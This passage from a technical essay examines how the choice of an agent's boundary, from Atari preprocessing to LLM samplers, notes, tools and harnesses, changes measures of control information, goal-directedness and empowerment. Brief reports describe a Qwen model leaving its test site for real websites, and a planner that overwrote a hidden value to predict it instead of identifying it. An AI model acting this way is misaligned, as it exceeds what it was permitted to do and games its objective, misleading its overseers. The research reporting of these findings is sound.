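The analyst can also check a boundary by shuffling each variable's record separately, which destroys any relation between the variables, and repeating the entire search on many such shuffles. A boundary found in the real data deserves attention only if it scores higher than the best boundary from nearly every shuffle. If successive measurements resemble each other, as room temperatures do, shifting the records in time by different amounts is better, because shuffling would also destroy that resemblance and make the test too easy to pass.

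A penalty for larger sets can also remove the unrelated coins. One common rule subtracts

(k_X − 1)(k_C − 1) × log₂ N / (2N)

from the estimate. For the world bit and its sensor, the penalty is 0.005 bits, which leaves their score at about 0.53. For five variables on each side, it is 4.8 bits, far more than the 1.16 bits the boundary appears to have. The penalized search therefore finds the right pair. In the sensor chain, however, the controller made of S1 and S3 loses only 0.10 of its 1.42 bits if there are 1,000 samples. The correlations it counts are real, so a penalty meant for noise hardly affects them, and no other boundary scores higher.

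An analyst can detect some irrelevant correlations only by intervening. Suppose two bits always agree and never change. Each may be keeping its own value, or the second may be copying the first at every step. The recordings are identical in both cases, so any score computed from them is too. But if the analyst flips the first bit, the second changes only if it is copying the first.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, proves that two cellular automata, grids of cells that update by fixed rules, can have identical histories and still contain different individuals. Doubrovinski's method overwrites a region of the grid and looks for later regions whose contents identify the change. The identification must succeed for at least three quarters of the possible changes. A later region must also be connected, of nearly minimal size and easy to locate with a short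 program. Doubrovinski notes that without some such constraint, the entire grid would trivially count as one individual.

Interventions on the sensor chain show the direction of influence. Forcing S3 to a new value changes the motor's command, but forcing the command does not change S3. These interventions do not determine where the controller begins, because forcing any of S1, S2 and S3 affects W.

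Kenton and colleagues' test can settle that question if some part of the chain adapts. Suppose someone rewires the motor so that it flips W when S3 is 0 instead of 1, and a technician then reverses the input to S3 so that W still usually ends at 0. Because the mechanism of S3 responds to a change in the consequences of S3, the algorithms label S3 as the decision, and S3 has 0.20 bits of information about W. If the technician instead reverses the input to S1, S1 becomes the decision and has 0.53 bits of information about W, although the parts and their error rates are the same.

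## A game-playing learner whose image preprocessing can sit on either side

Two analysts can agree about every part of a learner and everything it does but disagree about where it ends. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) describes a program that learns to play Atari games. The game produces a high-resolution screen image, a preprocessing step shrinks it, and a neural network uses the smaller image to choose a move. The shrinking can be counted as part of the game or part of the learner, and the program makes the same moves either way.

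The network learns to estimate Q*, the average total reward for taking a given action in a given state and playing as well as possible afterward, with later rewards usually weighted less. Q* depends on what counts as a state. On the full-size screen, a ball that touches the paddle and a ball that has just missed it are different states with very different values. If shrinking the image makes them look the same, they become one state with a single value somewhere in between. So each boundary has its own Q*, and someone has to decide which one the network is supposed to learn.

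### The two-context example

Jiang shows the consequences with a one-move game. The game starts in context A or B with equal probability, and its only action earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner cannot tell the contexts apart, and the only reward function it can represent predicts 0.5 in both.

If we treat distinguishing A from B as part of the game, and the game fails to distinguish them, there is only one context, with a reward that depends on a fair coin. The learner receives the same data and makes the same predictions under both descriptions.

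A standard theorem guarantees how much reward such a learner will earn:

reward ≥ best possible reward − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

C measures how well the data cover the available actions, and is 1 here because there is only one action. The error from limited data, ε, is zero if the learner has seen enough games. The last term, ε_approx, is the mean squared difference between the true reward function and the closest function the learner can represent.

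With one context, the prediction of 0.5 is right, so ε_approx is zero and the guarantee is 0.5. With two contexts, the prediction is off by 0.5 in each, so ε_approx is 0.25 and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. This guarantee is useless because rewards in this game are never negative. The learner still earns 0.5 on average, because only one action is available.

### Jiang's boundary-invariant analysis

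The algorithm doesn't depend on the boundary. It uses states only to compute its predictions, and its prediction for any data point is the same whatever the analyst calls the state. Jiang therefore requires that the assumptions of the analysis, and its definition of the best achievable reward, refer to states and actions only through the values of functions the learner can represent, averaged over data that arise naturally from play.

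Both restrictions are necessary. With a function that equals 1 on one screen and 0 on all others, we could use an average to identify that screen, and the analysis would again depend on which screens count as different. Averaging over data concentrated on a single screen would have the same effect.

Jiang then replaces the assumption that the learner can represent the true reward function with two conditions. The learner must be able to represent a function whose predictions are right on average for every policy the learner might adopt, and that function's mean squared error must be lower than any rival function's by exactly the mean squared difference between the two functions.

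Another of Jiang's examples shows why being right on average isn't enough. In it, both contexts pay 0.5, and the learner must choose between a function that predicts 1 in A and 0 in B and one that predicts 0.6 in both. The first function is right on average, but its mean squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the second. A learner that minimizes squared error will therefore choose the constant 0.6, which is wrong on average.

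In the original example, predicting 0.5 everywhere meets the new assumption under both descriptions, and both give a guarantee of 0.5. Jiang proves a similar result for fitted Q-iteration, a method for games with many moves that resembles the one Atari learners use. He calls the condition "not perfectly rigorous". He does not recommend giving up boundary-dependent analyses, which are often mathematically easier.

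The new guarantee compares the learner only with policies it could express. If the two-context game had two actions, one with a reward of 1 in A and another with a reward of 1 in B, a player who saw the context could always get 1. That player's action would carry 1 bit of information about the context. Jiang's learner would still average 0.5 and meet its guarantee, because none of the policies it is compared with can distinguish A from B.

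The best policy and the best possible reward therefore depend on the boundary. Any fixed policy has the same average reward wherever the boundary is, provided the game starts in the usual way, because we can measure that reward by running the policy for many games and averaging the scores.

### Entropy before and after shrinking

Control information behaves like the average reward. Let X be the raw image and Y the shrunken one. Since X determines Y, we can split the information that the raw image carries about the action C into two parts:

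I(X;C) = I(Y;C) + I(X;C|Y)

If the action depends only on the shrunken image, the discarded detail provides no further information about the action once Y is known. The last term is then zero, so the control information is the same for raw and shrunken images.

This requires the preprocessing to be deterministic. If a step were noisy, moving the boundary across it would change the control information, as it did in the sensor chain.

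Memory can also break the equality. If an enemy gets smaller between frames and the preprocessing erases it from the later one, a learner that remembers the earlier frame may still react to where the enemy was. Its action then carries information about the current raw image that the current shrunken image lacks. Including the remembered frames in both X and Y restores the equality.

Entropy reduction is less stable. The entropy of the raw image is the entropy of the shrunken image plus whatever uncertainty remains about the discarded detail, so

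ΔH(raw) = ΔH(shrunken) + [H(X|Y) − H(X'|Y')]

A small game illustrates the bracket's effect. A ship is in the left or right half of the screen, with equal probability, and occupies one of two pixels within that half. The shrunken image shows only which half the ship is in. The learner can keep the ship in its current half or switch it to the other, and it always puts the ship in the left half. The ship's pixel within the half changes independently of the action. All figures in the table are in bits.

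| Pixel within the half | Image | I(X;C) | ΔH | Blind baseline | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, then random | Shrunken | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Known, then random | Raw | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Random, then random again | Shrunken | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random, then random again | Raw | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random, then known | Shrunken | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random, then known | Raw | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

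When the pixel goes from known to random, the learner removes one bit of uncertainty while the game adds another. The entropy of the raw image doesn't fall, so an observer of raw images has no evidence that the learner used information. Letting the pixel become random before the first measurement fixes this. When the pixel goes from random to known, the entropy of the raw image falls by twice as much, but the blind baseline rises by the amount of the extra reduction, so the certificate stays at 1 bit.

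Estimates from data can differ from these true values. An analyst with 1,000 raw screens, all different, will estimate their entropy as log₂ 1,000, or just under 10 bits. If 1,000 later screens are also all different, the estimated entropy reduction is zero whatever the learner did. The usual estimate of control information is too high, as it was for the ten coins. Because no screen occurs twice, a player who ignores the screen and tosses a fair coin to choose between two moves seems to use 1 bit. Shrinking the images until they repeat makes both quantities easier to estimate.

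Jiang proves a related limit on what can be inferred from data. If no state ever repeats, rewards from coin tosses look exactly like rewards that are a fixed but unknown function of the state. For any number of samples, if there are enough possible states, no algorithm can reliably tell the two apart.

Returning to the same state and trying again would help, but what counts as the same state also depends on the boundary. An experimenter can restore the console's entire memory, including its random-number generator, so that the same move always has the same result. Or the experimenter can repeat the same moves and screens from the start of the game, and chance events may then turn out differently. Anyone who estimates a blind baseline by trying unused actions has to choose between these two methods.

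### An image crop in a 2026 experiment

A recent experiment has the same ambiguity. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a learner can use its surroundings as memory, as a walker uses a trail of breadcrumbs. The learners search a 13-by-13 grid for a goal. A simple linear learner with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible path to the goal outperformed one with 64 weights per action and no path. By the paper's measure, the difference of 48 weights per action is an upper limit on how much memory the path replaced.

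The linear learners with fewer weights also receive less of the image, because a preprocessing step crops it to fit. Martin and colleagues include this step in their formal definition of the agent, but in a footnote they describe it as part of the environment, like a camera the designer has chosen. In the next footnote, they say they can compare agents with different input channels in the same environment, which requires the crop to belong to the agent. If it belonged to the environment, the learners with 16 and 64 weights would be in different environments even without the path.

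### The argument that agency is frame-dependent

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) draws a general conclusion from cases like Jiang's. It treats agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argues that every measurement of agency must be relative to a reference frame. The frame includes a boundary, a choice of variables, a rule for which goals are meaningful, and a rule for which changes in behavior count as adaptation.

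They adapt four conditions for agency from work by Barandiaran and others, and claim that each is frame-dependent.

- **Individuality.** An agent must be separate from its surroundings, but nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries. Someone who feels their way with a stick can be an agent with or without the stick. Important quantities can change with the boundary, as Jiang showed.
- **Source of action.** An agent must originate its actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. With Kenton and colleagues' method, one plausible choice of variables can reveal an agent where another doesn't.
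- **Normativity.** An agent must have a goal, but any behavior fits some goal. One can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees wants 20 degrees. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.
- **Adaptivity.** An agent must adjust its behavior to what it observes. A fixed policy does so if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts.

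Control information takes a side on adaptivity, because it counts any dependence of the action on the state.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave a formal proof and a mathematical definition of a reference frame to later work.

Even as philosophy, the argument is limited. It shows that a measurement of agency needs a frame, because nobody can check the four conditions without one, but it doesn't show that the verdict changes with the frame for every system. The claim about sources of action is only that some cases depend on the choice of variables. And a system might meet one condition only in frames where it fails another. Whether it met each condition would then depend on the frame, but it would not be an agent in any frame.

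### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary. Jiang's example supports this if they mean that the system alone does not determine the frame, but not if they mean that there is no reason to prefer one frame to another. They don't consistently hold the second view themselves, since they ask which principles for selecting frames are defensible and mention predictive or explanatory power as a candidate. Such a principle could be defensible only if some frames were better than others.

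Jiang's appendix describes an expert whose boundary is possible but plainly wrong for training a learner from the expert's demonstrations. The learner has to raise its chance of winning, which is between 50% and 100%, by playing well before a final random event. If the expert can see how that event came out, it can always choose the winning last move. It then has no reason to play well beforehand, and its earlier moves may be worthless to a learner that can't see the outcome.

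The comparison with physics also counts against arbitrariness. A passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured from the train or the platform, but a simple formula converts one speed into the other, and observers in both places agree on whether two trains collide. The entropy formula converts between raw and shrunken images in the same way, and the control information is the same in both descriptions as long as the conditions above hold. Abel and colleagues do not say which measures of agency would convert or which would stay the same.

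Later work has mostly developed the idea in different directions without responding directly to the paper. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) cites the paper among recent work on AI agency and does not dispute it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), which has the same lead author, gives a further reason to expect frame-dependence. Under its definitions, swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

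In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) come closer to a principle for selecting frames. They accept that anything is an agent if its goal may be a constant, but point out that this predicts nothing. To count as a non-trivial agent, a system must respond rationally to a stated goal, and its policy must change in some circumstances. The broken thermostat fails this test, as does the working thermostat that failed Kenton and colleagues' test.

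They also require that a simplified model faithfully capture the more detailed one. In the ship game, the shrunken image meets this requirement because the ship's exact pixel within a half doesn't affect which half it is in next. If the ship could switch halves only from the pixel nearest the middle, the shrunken image would omit information needed to predict the switch, and an analyst would have a reason to reject it. But when the raw and shrunken descriptions are both faithful, an analyst can't use this requirement to choose between them.

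*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a little-known preprint, measures agency relative to several declared choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look. It denies that this is an arbitrary observer effect, and compares systems only when the choices match. For the Atari learner, that would mean measuring all competing programs on raw screens, or all of them on images shrunk in the same way. Matching the choices makes comparisons fair but doesn't show which choice is better.

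*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) notes that when researchers model agency from outside, the result may vary with the observer. It proposes explaining how an action begins within the system instead, but sets aside the question of how the system determines its own boundary. Saying that an action begins "within" the system already assumes a boundary. If an action begins when the shrinking step erases an obstacle from the image, it begins inside the learner only if that step is counted as part of the learner.

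Unlike Abel and colleagues, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is something people attribute to one another in social settings, not a measurable property of an individual. Control information is still well defined once the variables are fixed, whatever anyone calls the system. Their concern is that describing a model as an agent can shift blame away from the company that built it. The placement of a preprocessing step can also shift blame. If a robot hits someone whom the shrinking step had erased from its image, the manufacturer could assign that step to the environment and report that the robot acted correctly on everything it saw. An accident investigator would have good reason to count the step as part of the robot.

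## A language model with its sampler, notes and tools

An agent built on a language model has many steps that could sit on either side of the boundary, while the Atari learner had one. The model is a network that reads a text and gives a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. A sampler uses a random number to draw one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The context window is the text that the network can read at one time. A program called a harness selects what goes into that window, runs tools such as a web browser when the model outputs a command to use them, and may save notes for later. Some agents consist of several copies of the model that exchange messages.

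The controller could end at any of these points.

| Controller | What counts as its action |
|---|---|
| A group of activations, the numbers passed between the network's layers | The values of those activations |
| The network | Its list of probabilities |
| The network and the sampler | The chosen token |
| These and the context window | A finished message or tool request |
| These and the saved notes | The same, now with a memory that outlasts the window |
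| These and the tools | What the tool does, such as changing a file |
| Several copies together | Whatever they do jointly |

Tools are hard to place on one side of the boundary because what a tool does depends on both the agent and the environment. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) divides every interface into settings that belong to the agent, such as the wording of a query, and conditions that belong to the environment, such as permissions and rate limits. An analyst still has to list what belongs to each.

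Whether the system counts as an agent can depend on its saved notes. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require that an agent's actions depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, as well as on its abilities and surroundings. They conclude that the language models of the time were not agents, but that a larger architecture with added modules might be. By that standard, a boundary that excludes the notes may exclude the history the system needs to qualify as an agent.

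Suppose three copies of the model each estimate a fair world bit, with independent 10% error rates, and the bit flips if at least two estimates are 1. If the controller includes all three copies, their joint decision carries 0.82 bits about the world, and an observer can certify all of it. If the controller is only one copy, its estimate carries 0.53 bits. The other two copies then count as part of the dynamics and raise the blind baseline from 0 to 0.56 bits, so the observer can certify only 0.25 bits.

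### The sampler's random seed

A model ignores its input and chooses each of four actions with probability ¼. The sampler's random number comes from a seed, a starting value that fixes all the random numbers after it. If the seed is part of the controller, the action is independent of the controlled system and the control information is 0 bits. If the seed is part of the controlled system, the action is a function of that system and the control information is 2 bits. An analyst could make this change accidentally by using a log that stores the seed next to the input.

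The seed also affects the figures for a model that does use its input. Suppose a second model faces four equally likely situations, each with a different right action. It gives the right action a probability of 0.7 and each of the three wrong ones 0.1. All figures are in bits.

| Boundary | Model that ignores its input | Model that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Network only; its list of probabilities | 0 | 2 |
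| Network and sampler; the chosen action | 0 | 0.64 |
| The same, for an observer who knows the seed | 0 | 1.26 |
| The same, with the seed in the controlled system | 2 | 2 |

The network's probabilities identify the situation exactly, but the sampler loses about two thirds of that information. With the seed in the controlled system, a model that reads its input and one that doesn't both score 2 bits, so the measurement can't distinguish them.

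Csaky keeps the seed separate from the hidden state of the world and treats it as known, so that private randomness isn't counted as discovery. The 1.26 bits in the third row are calculated the same way, for a sampler that lays the four probabilities end to end in a fixed order, picks a random point along them, and takes the action whose segment contains that point. Another sampler with the same probabilities could give a different figure.

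Text that the model has already written can act like a random seed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids. Once the model had written out its reasoning, it gave the action it then chose a probability close to 1. The randomness had entered earlier, when the sampler chose the words of the reasoning. The researchers therefore estimated the model's uncertainty from how often it took each action over repeated runs. An analyst who counts the reasoning as part of the observed text would find almost no randomness in the action.

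### A notes file of 1,000 random bits

A model overwrites a file of 1,000 random bits with zeros. If the file belongs to the environment, the entropy reduction is 1,000 bits. The blind baseline is also 1,000 bits, because the same command works whatever the file contains, so an observer can't certify that the model used any information about the file. If the file is the model's own memory and the analyst leaves it out of the controlled system, the entropy reduction in that system is zero.

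Many agents work in folders that keep old versions of every file. If the controlled system includes that history, the 1,000 bits have only moved from the file to the archive, just as the one-bit device moved its bit into the register, and the entropy reduction is again zero.

The control information needed to clear the file also depends on the editing tool. If the model could only flip bits that it names, it would have to know which bits were 1. The blind baseline would then be zero, and clearing the file would take 1,000 bits of control information. If the editing program looks up the 1s itself, the control information is zero again.

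Erasing notes can also reduce the information a controller has about the outside world. If the notes file records 1,000 bits about that world and counts as part of the controller's state, overwriting it lowers I(X;C) from 1,000 bits to 0 without changing the world's entropy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) draws its accounting boundary around the agent's reusable memory and its means of acting. The energy needed for the erasure therefore counts as the agent's, and by Landauer's principle it is at least about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules at room temperature.

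### Identifying a hidden state or overwriting it

After clearing the file, the model can predict its contents perfectly. It could also have done so by reading the file and leaving it alone. Csaky distinguishes these two routes to perfect prediction. Let Q be the file's original contents, V its final contents, and M everything the agent retains, including its scratchpad and any external memory that counts as its own. If M determines V, then

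I(Q;M) ≥ I(Q;V)

because V cannot carry more information about Q than the memory that determines it. A model that reads the file and leaves it unchanged must hold 1,000 bits about Q. A model that overwrites it need hold none. One that clears the first 600 bits and leaves the rest must hold at least 400.

Csaky computed what optimal planners would do in four small problems. In one, a planner could inspect or overwrite a hidden 4-bit value. When the objective rewarded only accurate prediction of the final state, the planner overwrote the value and predicted the result perfectly. It then succeeded 6.2% of the time on a task that needed the original value, the same rate as guessing among 16 values. When the objective also counted the remaining uncertainty about the original value, the planner succeeded every time.

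The paper is a working draft, and Csaky built the problems so that these objectives would fail. The problems prove that the failure is possible, but they don't show that it is common in trained models. The inequality is more certain, since it follows in one step from the definition of mutual information.

Under the Touchette–Lloyd bound, a model gets no credit for overwriting the file, but it also gets none for reading all 1,000 bits, remembering them and then clearing the file. Csaky suggests varying the hidden state while keeping the record of the interaction fixed, and restricting the agent's actions. A model that can predict the file only when allowed to write to it has probably not identified the file's contents.

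### One network in different harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

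These scores measure task performance, not the entropy of the games before or after play or the information in the model's moves. The two headline figures also come from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in OpenAI's setup. At the setting that produced the 99.9%, it scored 54.8% in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best Standard score.

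OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in its own settings, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra showed a similar effect.

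For the Atari learner, the two boundaries described one program with one pattern of play, whereas the two harnesses make two different systems. Drawing the boundary around the network gives one controller that performed differently in two environments, while including the retained reasoning gives two controllers. Both descriptions fit the scores, but a score reported under the network's name alone omits the harness, which changed the score by more than 30 points. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

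In a third setup, Astra could run code. It wrote programs to read the board and plan moves, including one that searched for paths through a maze. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. If the maze solver counts as outside the controller, a model that starts it with the same command in every maze uses no information about the maze.

### Measurements on trained systems

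Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how well a supposed goal predicts a system's choices. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start with a decision and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every average utility the system could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They keep whichever of these policies best predicts the real decisions and compare it with uniform guessing. For one decision with n options, in bits,

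MEG = average of log₂(predicted probability of the option chosen) + log₂ n

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80% of the time. Its MEG is 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a mouse that always goes toward the cheese. For each mouse, the control information happens to equal the MEG.

The two measures differ if the cheese is always on the right. A mouse that always goes right still has a MEG of 1 bit, but its control information is zero because it has nothing to find out. The measures also differ if the random seed behind the first mouse's choices counts as part of what it observes. Its control information then rises from 0.28 bits to 1 bit, while its MEG stays at 0.28 bits as long as the utility depends only on the cheese.

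MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG has its own boundary problem. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy has the highest possible MEG with respect to its own actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would therefore reveal little. The researchers tested MEG on a 4-by-10 grid, with the states, moves and candidate utility functions fixed in advance. The neural network in these tests represented a possible utility function, not the agent. They left the hidden states of trained agents to future work.

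*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses subtasks to infer what each model is capable of, then assesses the model's goal-directedness on larger tasks relative to those capabilities. This avoids treating every failure as a lack of motivation, but the researchers choose the tasks, the goals and the division into subtasks.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate a quantity closer to control information, the number of bits an agent's action gives about a later state when the current state is known. This measures information from action to world, while control information is measured from world to action. The model that picks one of four actions at random has 0 bits of control information, but it would score 2 bits on their measure if the actions led to four different states. One that always took the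 single right action in each state has 2 bits of control information but would score zero. In the experiments, agents pursue varying goals that are not part of the estimator's input, so a capable agent's actions can vary even in the same state.

Song and colleagues count the prompt, the memory and the written reasoning as part of the agent, and the text it receives as observations of the environment. They also choose how far ahead to look. Changing what surrounds the network affected their estimate in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The estimate fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits when they removed the instruction to reason before acting, and rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits when the agent could see its previous three steps.

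The estimate can also rise because of behavior that doesn't help with the task. On one set of web tasks, a Qwen model left the test site for real websites in 40% of its runs. In a customer-service test, smaller models made up invalid tool requests and received various error messages. Both behaviors made later states depend more on the action.

Arghal and colleagues trained a small second network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations at three layers and a few token positions. The probe identified about 75% of the squares correctly before the model reasoned, compared with 60% afterward. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed grid. This suggests that many errors came from a poor map and not from the lack of a goal. The goal, the four moves and the standard for a correct move were fixed beforehand.

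Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, studied messages between the limbs of a simulated four-limbed walker with a trained controller. He predicted each limb's next command with and without the messages from the other limbs, and measured the difference in accuracy in bits. He specified which parts counted as limbs, messages and other inputs. The messages added 0.34 bits when the walker was intact and 2.28 bits when a limb and the central steering signal both failed. The second figure had a standard deviation of 2.32 across repeated trainings of the predictor. The controller was the same each time, so the spread came from the estimation.

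### Obstacles to using the bound

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no application of the Touchette–Lloyd bound to a trained model. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves a related bound. To hold a system in a steady state, a controller must gather information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to grow if control stopped. For example, if a bit flips at random once a second on average, keeping it at 0 for 70% of the time takes at least 0.49 bits of information per second. The paper applies the result to bits, particles, microbes and engines that run on information, all of which have known dynamics. Nobody has a comparable equation for how a company's software would change if an agent stopped maintaining it.

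The original bound has a more awkward baseline problem, because permission to delete files raises the blind baseline, as the option of opening the windows did for the thermostat. An observer can then certify nothing, even if the agent never deletes a file and repairs them all skilfully. The goal-based bound avoids this if success means that the software works, but someone would then have to find the best policy for writing repairs without seeing the fault, and that policy could choose any text the model can produce.

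Estimation is difficult even with a suitable baseline. Long prompts rarely repeat, so counting how often each prompt leads to each action fails, as it did for raw Atari screens. Song and colleagues compare learned summaries of the text, and their estimates track the exact values well in small games. Their training method, InfoNCE, trains a model to pick the true later observation from a set of alternatives, and the model's performance gives a lower bound on mutual information. In the standard form of InfoNCE, this bound cannot exceed log₂ K bits for a set of K observations, so showing that a language model had used 1,000 bits would take a set of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ observations. Song and colleagues also obtained some negative estimates, which they attribute to the approximation because the exact quantity cannot be negative.

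If C is a whole layer's activations at every token position, I(X;C) can equal the full entropy of the prompt, including details that never affect what the model does, because two different prompts almost always produce at least slightly different activations. Rounding the activations lowers the figure, but the result then depends on how coarsely the analyst rounds. Moving deterministic image preprocessing across the boundary left the Atari learner's control information unchanged only because C was the action, not the learner's internal numbers.

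It is also unclear which activations to choose. In GPT-OSS-20B, one layer has 2,880 activations at each token position, which allows 2²⁸⁸⁰ possible groups, and searching them for the highest score would bring back the bias from trying many partitions. In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved, and the model's choice of action changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once. Information that a probe can read in one layer therefore may not control the action from that layer. If an analyst makes that layer the controller, the other layers become part of the dynamics. If the layer's activations make no difference to the action, the dynamics produce the same result whatever the controller does. The blind baseline is then at least as large as the entropy reduction, so the observer can certify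 no information, even if the layer contains a complete map of the grid.
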